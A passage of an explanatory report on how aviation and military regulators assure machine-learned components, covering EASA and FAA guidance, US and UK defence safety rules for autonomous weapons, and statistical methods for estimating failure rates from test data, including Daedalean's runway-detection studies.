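The concept papers are guidance, and EASA applies them to individual projects through special conditions. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. Issue 02 covers Levels 1 and 2. It restricts supervised learning to level C and below, and unsupervised learning, which uses data without labels, to level D. EASA set these limits because it has little operational experience with such components and because nobody has yet worked out how to meet some of the objectives for higher levels.

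On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it would at first limit the criticality of AI systems and prohibit learning in operation. Developers would also have to keep their datasets independent and monitor their systems' performance in service.

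The general specifications need a second proposal to connect them to the existing rules for each part of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the rulemaking task, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, covering areas from aircraft design to ground handling. EASA planned the second proposal for 2026, but *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that it had not yet appeared. The comment period for the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments.

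Meanwhile, on 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance, the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), this issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules and facts) and Level 3. The guidance is therefore starting to cover aircraft that nobody supervises, while the proposed rules cover only systems under a person's oversight.

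The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks the proposed rules may go too far. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI systems operational authority. It objects mainly to Level 2, where a system can carry out its own decisions. The association also considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can follow how they reach their outputs. If EASA applied that standard strictly, it would have to reject most deep networks, including a Level 1 runway finder that only advises the pilot. EASA is more permissive and lets developers use other safety measures to compensate for limited insight into how a system works.

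EASA's rulemaking also responds to the EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and phases in its obligations. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, which apply across many industries, include risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* links several of EASA's ethics objectives to these requirements. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that authorities take the requirements into account when they write aviation rules, and EASA issued NPA 2025-07 in response. The runway finder's manufacturer would thus meet the Act's requirements largely through aviation certification.

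### The FAA's six characteristics

The FAA wants to learn from individual projects before it writes general guidance. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA argues that AI techniques and their uses vary so much that one guideline may not be able to specify a single type of evidence for all of them. Companies therefore negotiate an Issue Paper for each project, as Collins did for its Recommended Cruise Level function. The FAA plans to publish answers that recur across several projects as position papers on particular uses, and later as advisory circulars. In the roadmap, it scheduled the first position papers for early 2026 but gave no date for the circulars.

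The roadmap also recommends starting where accidents would do less harm. The FAA may find level D appropriate on a small drone, even for a system that could cause a loss of control. In 2024, the FAA thought regulators might agree within three to five years on common methods for learned components in highly critical functions.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that determine how reliably a trained model meets its requirements. The definitions below come from Bezzecchi and colleagues, and the last column applies them to the runway finder.

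| Characteristic | Definition | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data | Distance in pixels between the network's corners and the labelled ones |
| Behaviour | The output for inputs inside the design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Corners reported for a runway in clear weather, and for a motorway |
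| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | Average error at airports that are new to the network |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95% confidence that at least 98% of results are within the permitted error |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | Movement of the corners when the image gets a little brighter |
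| Data completeness | How well the modelling data cover the valid inputs | Share of the combinations of distance, light and weather that have images |

The list does not set pass thresholds. For each system, the applicant must write requirements based on the six characteristics and then supply evidence that the deployed system meets them.

The difference between precision and expected error is important because a network that has memorised its training images will have excellent precision on them and a large expected error elsewhere. The definition of behaviour is less helpful, because an output is unintended under it only if the input lies outside the design domain. The landing-gear network that ignored the flaps went wrong on an ordinary input inside its domain, so under the FAA's definitions engineers would have to detect that fault as an error or as a gap in the data.

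### Process evidence and measurements

The FAA objects that the draft of ED-324/ARP6983 emphasises development processes over evaluation of the deployed model. This concern is reasonable, because a company could manage its data and training impeccably and still produce a runway-detection network that misses one runway in twenty, which it would discover only by measuring the network's performance.

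The committee argues in its slides that a systematic process limits development errors and unintended behaviour, and that the required effort rises with the consequences of a failure. A stronger argument for process evidence is that nobody can interpret the measurements without it. If a network scored 99% on a test, the FAA would need the development records to check whether the developers had already used the test images to correct the network, and therefore how far to trust the score.

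Measurements can also miss a gap that the training and test data share, as in the landing-gear example. To discover that the data contain no images of wet runways, someone has to compare the images with the description of the operational design domain, and also check that the description includes rain.

The FAA accepts part of this argument, since its list includes data completeness. The committee includes verification of the trained model in the life cycle and calls its approach performance-based, so the two sides disagree mostly about emphasis. The FAA is right that approval should depend on how well the deployed network performs, because good records do not make a high error rate acceptable. But the FAA also needs those records to believe that the error rate is low.

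Until the FAA and EASA agree on a common approach, a manufacturer that sells in both markets may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the extra cost could keep learned components out of aircraft altogether. They recommend that the two agencies review some early projects together and use their existing safety agreement to accept each other's findings.

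## Military rules for learned components

In defence, the organisation that approves a system usually also pays for it, uses it and is harmed by delays, whereas a civil regulator neither buys nor flies the aircraft it approves. Military rules therefore rely heavily on officials who formally accept the remaining risk. The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, leaving their regulation to governments. Its requirements would apply to a weapon's target detector only if someone also used the detector for civil purposes.

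### Risk acceptance under MIL-STD-882E

The basic US safety standard for military systems is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The edition in force is Change 1, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (27 September 2023).

Engineers first rate each hazard by the worst accident it could cause. A catastrophic accident could kill or totally disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could leave someone partly disabled, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal accident causes lost working days, and a negligible one causes none. The FAA's catastrophic class differs in requiring at least two deaths.

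Engineers then estimate how likely the accident is and read the risk level from a matrix:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

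"Improbable" generally means a probability of less than one in a million. That figure can't be compared directly with the FAA's one in a billion per flight hour, because each military programme sets its own numerical definitions and may measure probability over an item's whole life.

The risk level determines who must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it, but no cell in the matrix forbids a system. Under long-standing Pentagon practice, a programme manager can accept Medium and Low risks, a more senior executive accepts Serious ones, and the service's top acquisition official accepts High ones. For Serious and High risks, a user representative of equal rank to the person accepting the risk must also agree.

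The standard limits how a programme may reduce risk. Engineers should remove the hazard if they can, then change the design, then add protective devices, then warnings. Procedures and training come last, and a programme should avoid relying on them alone when an accident could be catastrophic or critical.

### A target detector in four roles

The matrix does not work for software, because the standard does not allow a software function's failure probability to be based on historical data. Engineers instead combine the severity of the potential accident with the software's degree of control. This gives a criticality index from 1 to 5, which determines the level of rigour, or how deeply the programme must analyse and test the software.

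Suppose an army base has a gun that shoots down small drones. A camera feeds a neural network trained to recognise hostile drones, and the worst error would be to mistake a friendly helicopter for one. People could die, so the severity is catastrophic in every version of the system. The network's role can still change:

| Role of the network | Control category | Index | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|---|
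| Suggests where the operator should look, and the operator identifies the target by other means | 4, influential | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, in-depth safety testing |
| Labels the target as hostile, and the operator decides whether to fire after checking radar and other independent sources | 3, redundant fault tolerant | 2 | The same, plus analysis of the design |
| Fires the gun, with time for an independent safety mechanism to stop it | 2, semi-autonomous | 1 | The same, plus analysis of the code |
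| Fires the gun with no time for anyone or anything to stop it | 1, autonomous | 1 | No further work |

The same frozen network moves from index 3 to index 1 with its weights unchanged. The first row is slightly lenient, because category 4 covers "safety-related" information, and the standard reserves that term for marginal and negligible accidents. A strict assessor might put even the adviser in category 3.

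At this severity, the scale reaches its highest level before the last step, so removing the last chance to stop a wrong shot does not increase the minimum work required. It should still affect the assessment of the overall risk.

The analyses themselves are a bigger problem, because examining a network's design and code reveals little about what it will do. The network's weights do count as software, which the standard defines as instructions and data together. A programme could write tasks better suited to learned components, such as checks on the training data, but the standard's minimum list of tasks does not mention data.

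A programme that leaves out required work at index 1 has to record the software's contribution as a High risk. Its manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk. In civil certification, an applicant who cannot meet an objective has to offer other evidence that the regulator will accept. Under MIL-STD-882E, a senior official can accept the risk without such evidence. The gap is at least recorded as a risk, but nobody has established how often the gun will fire at helicopters.

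According to 2024 slides from NDIA, the US defence industry association, a technical working group had identified 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E, and the Air Force would prepare a successor, MIL-STD-882F, if the services agreed to one.

### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

A separate Department of Defense policy, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can choose their own targets. Its latest public issue is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

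Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive leaves that phrase undefined. Its testing requirements are more concrete, and they apply however the military buys the weapon:

- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures.
- The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break it off or ask the operator.
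- Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's autonomy algorithms using new data.
- After the first operational tests, further changes need new tests to show that they have not weakened critical safety features.

The third requirement has no counterpart in the civil rules described so far. A civil manufacturer can leave a network unchanged for years, but a military manufacturer may have to retrain one within days because the enemy has changed the shape of its drones. Each retraining makes some earlier test evidence out of date, and more frequent updates leave less time to test each one.

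Three senior officials, including the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must also approve some autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. In the second review, they verify the test results, the legal review, the training of operators and the arrangements for detecting changes in the weapon's environment or data.

Most versions of the base-defence gun would not need this review. The first two are semi-autonomous, because the operator selects the target. The third is autonomous, but the directive exempts weapons that defend an occupied base against sudden or massed attack, provided they aim at objects and an operator can step in before unacceptable damage occurs. Only the fourth needs senior approval, because the operator can no longer stop it. MIL-STD-882E, by contrast, requires its highest rigour as soon as the gun can fire by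 itself.

Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 issue added a flowchart and a working group to guide programmes through the process, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the testing requirements. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers and make the reviews transparent, and noted that the directive does not bind the CIA.

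A weapon's classification can depend on how soldiers use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but in practice an operator has approved each attack, which makes them semi-autonomous. A new operating procedure could make such a drone count as autonomous without any change to its software. The directive covers this case by forbidding commanders to use a weapon outside the exempt categories without specific approval.

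The phrase "specific target group" is harder to interpret. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a particular tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for the individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected. The distinction also affects the evidence needed for a learned detector, because finding a formation at a known place is much easier than picking out one tank among other vehicles.

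### Changes to US test oversight and AI policy

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the people who buy them. Under Directive 3000.09, it oversees the standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, approves the test plans of major programmes and sets rules for collecting data after fielding.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He wrote in a memo that a review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that the smaller office might be unable to oversee critical programmes properly.

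The cut left the testing requirements in place, and the armed services still run their own tests. But fewer people outside the programmes can now check whether a test was realistic. This matters more for learned components than for conventional software, because reviewers can learn little from a network's design and have to depend more on the tests.

According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the magazine calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

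The dispute was mainly about who decides how the military uses AI, but it also affects assurance. A civil developer describes the conditions in which a component works, and nobody may use it outside those conditions without new evidence. A vendor that has agreed to allow any lawful use can still publish such limits, but the Pentagon then decides whether to keep to them. If it goes beyond them, it has to find its own evidence that the model works in the new conditions.

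On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, and argues that competitors are fielding autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing them. The privacy organisation EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

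The memorandum also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September. No new version seems to have appeared by early December. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to Congress's annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for the bill to include wider safeguards. A law would be harder to change than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive.

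### Named duty holders in the United Kingdom

British rules start from a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Defence Standard 00-056 requires contractors to manage safety and supply such a case. Defence Standard 00-055 adds requirements for software and programmable electronics, and lets contractors build on civil standards such as DO-178C. A developer of a learned component can therefore offer new kinds of evidence more easily than under a fixed list of objectives, but must also persuade someone that the evidence is enough.

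British rules require risk to be tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that the people responsible must keep reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. MIL-STD-882E, by contrast, calls for reducing risk to the lowest acceptable level within the limits of cost, schedule and performance. On paper, the British rule makes it harder to use a tight schedule as a reason to stop reducing risk.

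In military aviation, the person to persuade is a duty holder, a senior officer who is personally responsible for the risk to life from the aircraft under their command. Duty holders form a chain up to the head of the service. A duty holder who cannot justify a risk has to reduce it, refer it up the chain or stop the flying. The Military Aviation Authority, which sets the rules, was created in response to the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod and its crew of 14 over Afghanistan in 2006.

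The Ministry of Defence added rules for AI in November 2024 with JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. It covers the whole life of a system, including its data, training, testing and use, and applies well beyond weapons. Each major part of the ministry must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for whether that part's AI follows the ministry's ethical principles. These principles include human responsibility, reliability, and sufficient understanding of a system by the people who work with it.

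JSP 936 applies alongside the safety rules, so at least two people answer for a learned component in a British military aircraft. The Responsible AI Senior Officer answers for how the organisation develops and uses AI, and the duty holder answers for the danger to life. Naming them makes it harder for a committee to approve a risk that nobody has taken responsibility for. But neither of them gains a better way to measure how the network will behave, and a duty holder may have to judge an error rate that even specialists find hard to interpret.

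### Differences from civil approval

Military need can justify a risk that a civil regulator would refuse. Under the directive's definition of failure, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, not seeking the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A gun that never fires would avoid hitting a helicopter but leave the base unprotected. A besieged base may have no safer alternative to firing, whereas an airliner can stay on the ground.

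The directive also counts enemy jamming, decoys and false signals as causes of failure, whereas a civil safety assessment mostly deals with weather, wear and honest mistakes. Enemy action makes test scores less reliable as predictions of performance in service. A network that misses 1% of drones in a test will miss about 1% in service if the drones it meets resemble those in the test. But an enemy who discovers which drones it misses will send only those, and the miss rate could approach 100% even if the original test had no faults.

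Military operating conditions are harder to describe in advance than civil ones, even without an enemy. The runway finder's manufacturer can list the airports and weather in which pilots may use it. An army may buy a detector for one desert base and need it two years later in a snowy city, among civilian vehicles absent from its training data. The directive requires monitoring for such changes and further tests when they matter, but a commander under attack may be unable to wait for the results.

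Finally, outsiders see little of the military's evidence, with good reason, since publishing a detector's weaknesses would help the enemy exploit them. The White House's memorandum provides for test methods at "appropriate classification levels", so some of the methods may also stay secret. Civil aviation keeps commercial data confidential too, but its regulator is separate from the manufacturer and the airline. When the military withholds evidence from the public, the main independent check is an office inside the same department, and in the United States that office is now about half its former size.

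### How fast to field

The strongest reason for faster fielding is that delay also kills people. Drones change within months, so a defence that arrives after two years of testing may be designed for a threat that no longer exists. In October 2026 Hegseth issued a directive to speed up the purchase of counter-drone weapons. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected version of the directive followed in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth had also ordered a new portfolio manager for unmanned systems.

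Here is how the argument works for the base-defence gun, using invented numbers. Suppose more testing would take six months, in which the base expects ten drone attacks, each with a 10% chance of killing one person. If the gun would stop half the attacks, fielding it now would reduce expected deaths from 1 to 0.5. If the tests so far suggest that its mistakes would cause 0.1 expected deaths in the same period, fielding it now is clearly better.

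But the estimate of 0.1 expected deaths comes from the tests that the army wants to cut short. If the network is ten times worse around real helicopters than in the test images, its mistakes cause one expected death and the gun does more harm than good. Without further tests, nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

Critics also doubt that people will catch the errors that testing misses. At a Washington hearing in September, they warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing came after a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran. If the critics are right, a detector classed as advisory can in practice determine what gets hit, even though it has undergone less analysis than the standard requires for an automatic trigger.

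The argument for fielding quickly is convincing when a particular weapon is needed against a threat that is already killing people. It supports accepting a stated risk for a limited time, preferably with the network in an advisory role while testing continues. It is a much weaker reason to shrink the test office. Cutting independent testers does not make a network safer or its error rate easier to measure, and an army that wants to retrain its detectors every few weeks will need more testing capacity.

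## Statistical evidence from test data

Whichever rules apply, safety assurance requires an estimate of how often a learned component will fail in service. The direct way to get one is to run the component on many examples with known answers and count the mistakes. Calculating a failure rate from this count is simple, but it assumes that the test examples are independent of one another and resemble the inputs the component will receive in service. Both assumptions are hard to satisfy with images from an aircraft.

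### Testing without a failure

Suppose a component fails on a fraction p of its uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n uses without a failure is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If this chance is below 5% for some value of p, engineers who see n uses without a failure can rule that value out with 95% confidence. The largest value they cannot rule out solves (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05. For small p the left side is close to e<sup>−np</sup>, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

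p ≈ 3/n

For example, 300 trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 1%. The same rule works for hours of operation if the average failure rate stays constant. The table applies this rule to the FAA's targets. The last column uses the fleet from Rushby's reconstruction, 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Target per hour | Hours needed without a failure | One aircraft flying non-stop | Fleet of 100 |
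|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>-3</sup> | 3,000 | 4 months | 4 days |
| 10<sup>-5</sup> | 300,000 | 34 years | 1 year |
| 10<sup>-7</sup> | 30 million | 3,400 years | 100 years |
| 10<sup>-9</sup> | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 10,000 years |

One failure during the test raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so engineers aiming for 10<sup>-5</sup> would need about 470,000 hours in total.

A large fleet could collect enough data to demonstrate the level C target of 10<sup>-5</sup>, but a normal test programme, with a few aircraft and a few years, could not. Recordings help because engineers can replay old landings through a new network in days, although somebody has to fly, record and label those landings first.

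### Why the highest targets are out of reach

Two papers published in 1993 made the general case that nobody can demonstrate the highest targets by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli started from arithmetic like that in the table, then looked for ways to shorten the testing. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improving trend. This also takes too long, because the last faults that must be fixed to reach a very low failure rate appear very rarely.

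Engineers can also combine several separately written programs. If two networks each miss one sign in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same sign once in a million. But engineers can't assume independence, because difficult inputs can cause every version to fail at once, as with the paired sign networks. To confirm the one-in-a-million figure directly, they would need three million trials without a joint miss, as many as for a single network with that failure rate.

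Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an assessor should believe after a long run without failures. If the assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of surviving another s hours after t hours without a failure is

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only one half. To show that a ten-hour flight carries a failure risk of 10<sup>-8</sup>, or 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour, a system has to run for about a billion hours without a failure. An assessor can reach that conclusion after a shorter test only if they were already almost certain of it on other grounds.

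For conventional software, those other grounds are the evidence that the code contains no mistakes. There can be no such evidence for a vision network with a measured error rate.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a method that needs far fewer samples. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability, and developers would check it with a tool called RoMA. The tool adds small random disturbances to an input, records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer each time, and fits a bell curve to these scores. The tail of the curve gives an estimate of how often the network would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did in the sample. On small collision-avoidance networks, the estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1%.

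The method is weakest in the tail of the curve. For a probability of 10<sup>-9</sup>, the tail begins about six standard deviations from the mean, where no practical sample has any points to check the curve against. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a bell curve. The method also covers only disturbances of inputs that the tester already has, so it could not be used to find out how a network behaves in fog if nobody had collected foggy images.

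### Bounds on a measured error rate

A vision network will usually make some mistakes in a large test, so engineers need to know how far the measured error rate could be from the true one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives an answer for any number of mistakes. For n independent samples,

P(measured and true error rates differ by more than ε) ≤ 2e<sup>−2nε²</sup>

If the engineers will accept a probability δ of being wrong, they can set the right side equal to δ and solve for n:

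n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this comes to about 18,400 samples. Halving the margin quadruples the number, and a margin of 10<sup>-5</sup> would take about 18 billion. The zero-failure rule needs only 300 samples to show an error rate below 1%, but it applies only if the model makes no errors on them. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true error rate, so it can require more samples than necessary. If the true rate is near 10%, a normal approximation gives the same margin with about 3,500 samples.

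The formula also holds only if engineers choose the network before they look at the test data. If they compare k networks on the same data and keep the best, its score is partly luck, and the 2 inside the logarithm becomes 2k. Choosing among 100 networks raises the requirement from 18,400 samples to about 41,500.

One could try to use the training data instead of a test set by treating training as a choice among all the networks it could have produced. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with about 2.25 million weights. At 32 bits per weight, there are 2<sup>72,000,000</sup> possible networks, and the formula requires about 250 billion images. With the 200,000 real images available, it guarantees only that the error rate on new images is at most 1,100 percentage points above the rate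 on the training images, which is meaningless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

This is the simplest bound based on a model's complexity. Tighter bounds use the fact that a trained network often works just as well after compression or slight changes to its weights, but they are still very loose. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, that guarantees an accuracy of just over 5% for a network whose measured accuracy is 65%. They recommend measuring performance on a large separate dataset and using complexity bounds only as a warning that a network may have memorised its training data.

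### Daedalean's landing and traffic studies

Balduzzi and colleagues worked at Daedalean, a Swiss company that has carried out the most detailed public studies of learned components with aviation regulators. In its first project with EASA, which ended in 2020, Daedalean used a visual landing system to work out the W-shaped life cycle. The second project used a system that spots other aircraft in camera images. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) examined how to keep a network's performance guarantees when engineers move it to the aircraft's computer, and how the network's errors affect the conventional software that tracks objects from one image to the next.

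The project with the FAA, from September 2020 to September 2021, again dealt with landing. A camera takes six images a second. One network, similar to the traffic detector, finds the runway, and a second works out the runway's outline from a small crop of the image. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position, using the runway's width from a database, and smooths the result over time.

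The company collected more than 200,000 real images at 14 airports in Europe and the United States. A trained person needed about 20 seconds to label each one. Engineers added more than 30,000 synthetic images and trained on about 85% of the total. To save money, they used the validation sets instead of preparing a final test set, so the results are probably somewhat better than a fresh test would have given.

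These validation sets show how much an error rate depends on the way engineers divide the data. The table gives one of the network's six outputs, the distance in the image from the near end of the runway to the point where the runway's edges would meet. The figures come from partway through training. The network also estimates its uncertainty, and if its estimates are correct, about 68% of its errors should fall within one standard deviation.

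| Validation images | Median error (pixels) | Error exceeded in 5% of images (pixels) | Errors within one stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New approaches to a Florida runway used in training | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| New approaches to a runway at Brno used in training | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways absent from training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

The median error was almost ten times larger on new runways than on the familiar one in Florida. The network's confidence did not fall in proportion, so its uncertainty estimate was least reliable where the errors were largest. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some features of the runways in its training data, and that it needed data from more runways, a simpler design or more variation in training.

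The errors followed a bell curve closely in the middle and least closely at the extremes, which are the part that a method like RoMA depends on.

In March 2021 Daedalean flew 18 approaches in Florida in a Cessna 182, with FAA staff on board. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), which is a company press release, the system performed well and found an unfamiliar runway from almost 5 km away. The full study reports several failures too:

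- On two approaches with deliberately sharp turns, the system lost the runway for a few seconds, because the onboard computer could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds.
- On two of four approaches to an unfamiliar runway at Vero Beach, it also picked up a parallel runway, could not settle on the right one and gave no guidance.
- Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.
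- In the evening, FAA pilots could see a runway that the system did not detect.
- On another approach it slightly underestimated distance and height, because the database had the wrong runway width.

Eighteen approaches are too few to measure a failure rate that would matter to a regulator. Even if all of them had gone perfectly, engineers could have concluded only that fewer than about 15% of such approaches would fail. The flights were more useful for finding kinds of failure, such as the problem with the river, which a test set containing only pictures of runways would not have revealed.

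### How many independent samples a video contains

All the formulas so far apply to independent samples, but successive video frames are far from independent. If a shadow across the runway causes the network to make an error in one frame, it will probably cause one in the next.

Balduzzi and colleagues measured how long the outline network's errors persist and found a correlation time of about three seconds, or 18 frames. A 90-second approach has 540 frames, but they give an estimate of the average error only about as precise as 30 independent samples would.

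Correlation between frames weakens a guarantee that the study gives as an illustration. The researchers measured an average error of 0.284 standard deviations in one output and calculated that the true average lies within 0.029 of it. They assumed that they had seen the same results on a million independent images, or about 46 hours of flight with a runway in view. With the correlation included, a million frames are equivalent to only about 55,000 independent samples, and the margin grows to about 0.12. The researchers also left out one runway because the network's errors on it were strongly biased, so the guarantee doesn't cover the kind of runway that an operator would most want to know about.

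Frames also share their runway, season and camera. More video from the same 14 airports would improve the estimate for those airports but do little to show whether the network works at a new one. For that question, the sample size is the number of airports. Even if engineers had kept all 14 for testing and the network had worked at every one, they could not have ruled out, with 95% confidence, that it would fail at 19% of other airports.

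### From missed images to failed landings

If the network fails to detect the runway in a single image, it doesn't matter to the pilot as long as the display keeps showing the runway. Daedalean's software continues to track a runway through a few missed frames by predicting its position, and drops it after a set number of consecutive misses.

Balduzzi and colleagues calculated how this affects the failure rate for a network that misses 10% of images, over a track lasting five minutes, or 1,800 frames. The probability of losing the runway is about 0.016 if five misses in a row are enough to lose it, and 1.6 × 10<sup>-7</sup> if it takes ten. An ordinary network combined with simple conventional software thus seems to make a very reliable system.

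The calculation assumes that misses are independent from frame to frame, as the researchers point out. Suppose instead that misses come in spells of three seconds. Five minutes contain 100 three-second periods, and if the network misses the runway throughout 10% of them, it is almost certain to exceed ten misses in a row at least once, even though the share of missed images is the same as in the independent case. This is only an illustration, because the researchers measured the three-second figure on the outline network, not on the detector. A full assessment would have to measure how long the detector's misses last.

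Tracking also does little against mistakes whose cause persists from frame to frame. False detections scattered at random across the image rarely line up into a believable track, but the river with two bridges was in every frame, so the false detections it caused could form one.

The acceptable failure rate depends on whether a pilot is flying the aircraft. In Daedalean's hazard assessment, undetected wrong guidance is a major failure when a pilot can see the runway and check the guidance against it, which puts the function at level C. If the aircraft lands itself, the same error can cause a crash, and the function moves to level A. The target failure rate is then 10,000 times lower, and the zero-failure rule requires 10,000 times as much testing.

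### From a system target to a model requirement

Engineers can also work backwards from the system's target to determine how well a network must perform. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for an emergency braking system that detects "no entry" signs during taxiing. The system is adapted from earlier work by a team that included the sign classifier's developers.

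A missing alert is a minor failure because the pilot also watches for signs, so the target is 10<sup>-3</sup> per flight hour. A fault tree allots 4 × 10<sup>-4</sup> per flight to signs that the learned component misses. Flights average two signs each, which leaves 2 × 10<sup>-4</sup> per sign.

The component gets 12 images of each sign and raises the alert if it detects the sign in at least six. The alert therefore fails if the network misses seven or more. If p is the chance of missing the sign in one image, and the images are independent, then

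P(no alert) = Σ C(12, i) p<sup>i</sup> (1 − p)<sup>12−i</sup>, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. A miss rate of 0.124 gives exactly the permitted 2 × 10<sup>-4</sup>. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, where the formula gives about 5 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. For the test he takes half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1 as the margin and accepts a 0.1% chance of error. Hoeffding's inequality then requires 26,393 independent images.

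Unlike existing guidance, the method gives a developer a traceable reason for requiring a miss rate of 10% rather than 20% or 1%. It also shows why a network that misses one image in ten could be acceptable. But it considers only missed signs, not false alarms, and Pai says this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

The more serious problem is again that misses may not be independent. A network that misses 10% of images at random meets the target. If a network instead detects nine signs in every image of them and never detects a tenth because it is faded, it also misses 10% of images, but it fails to raise the alert for one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate.

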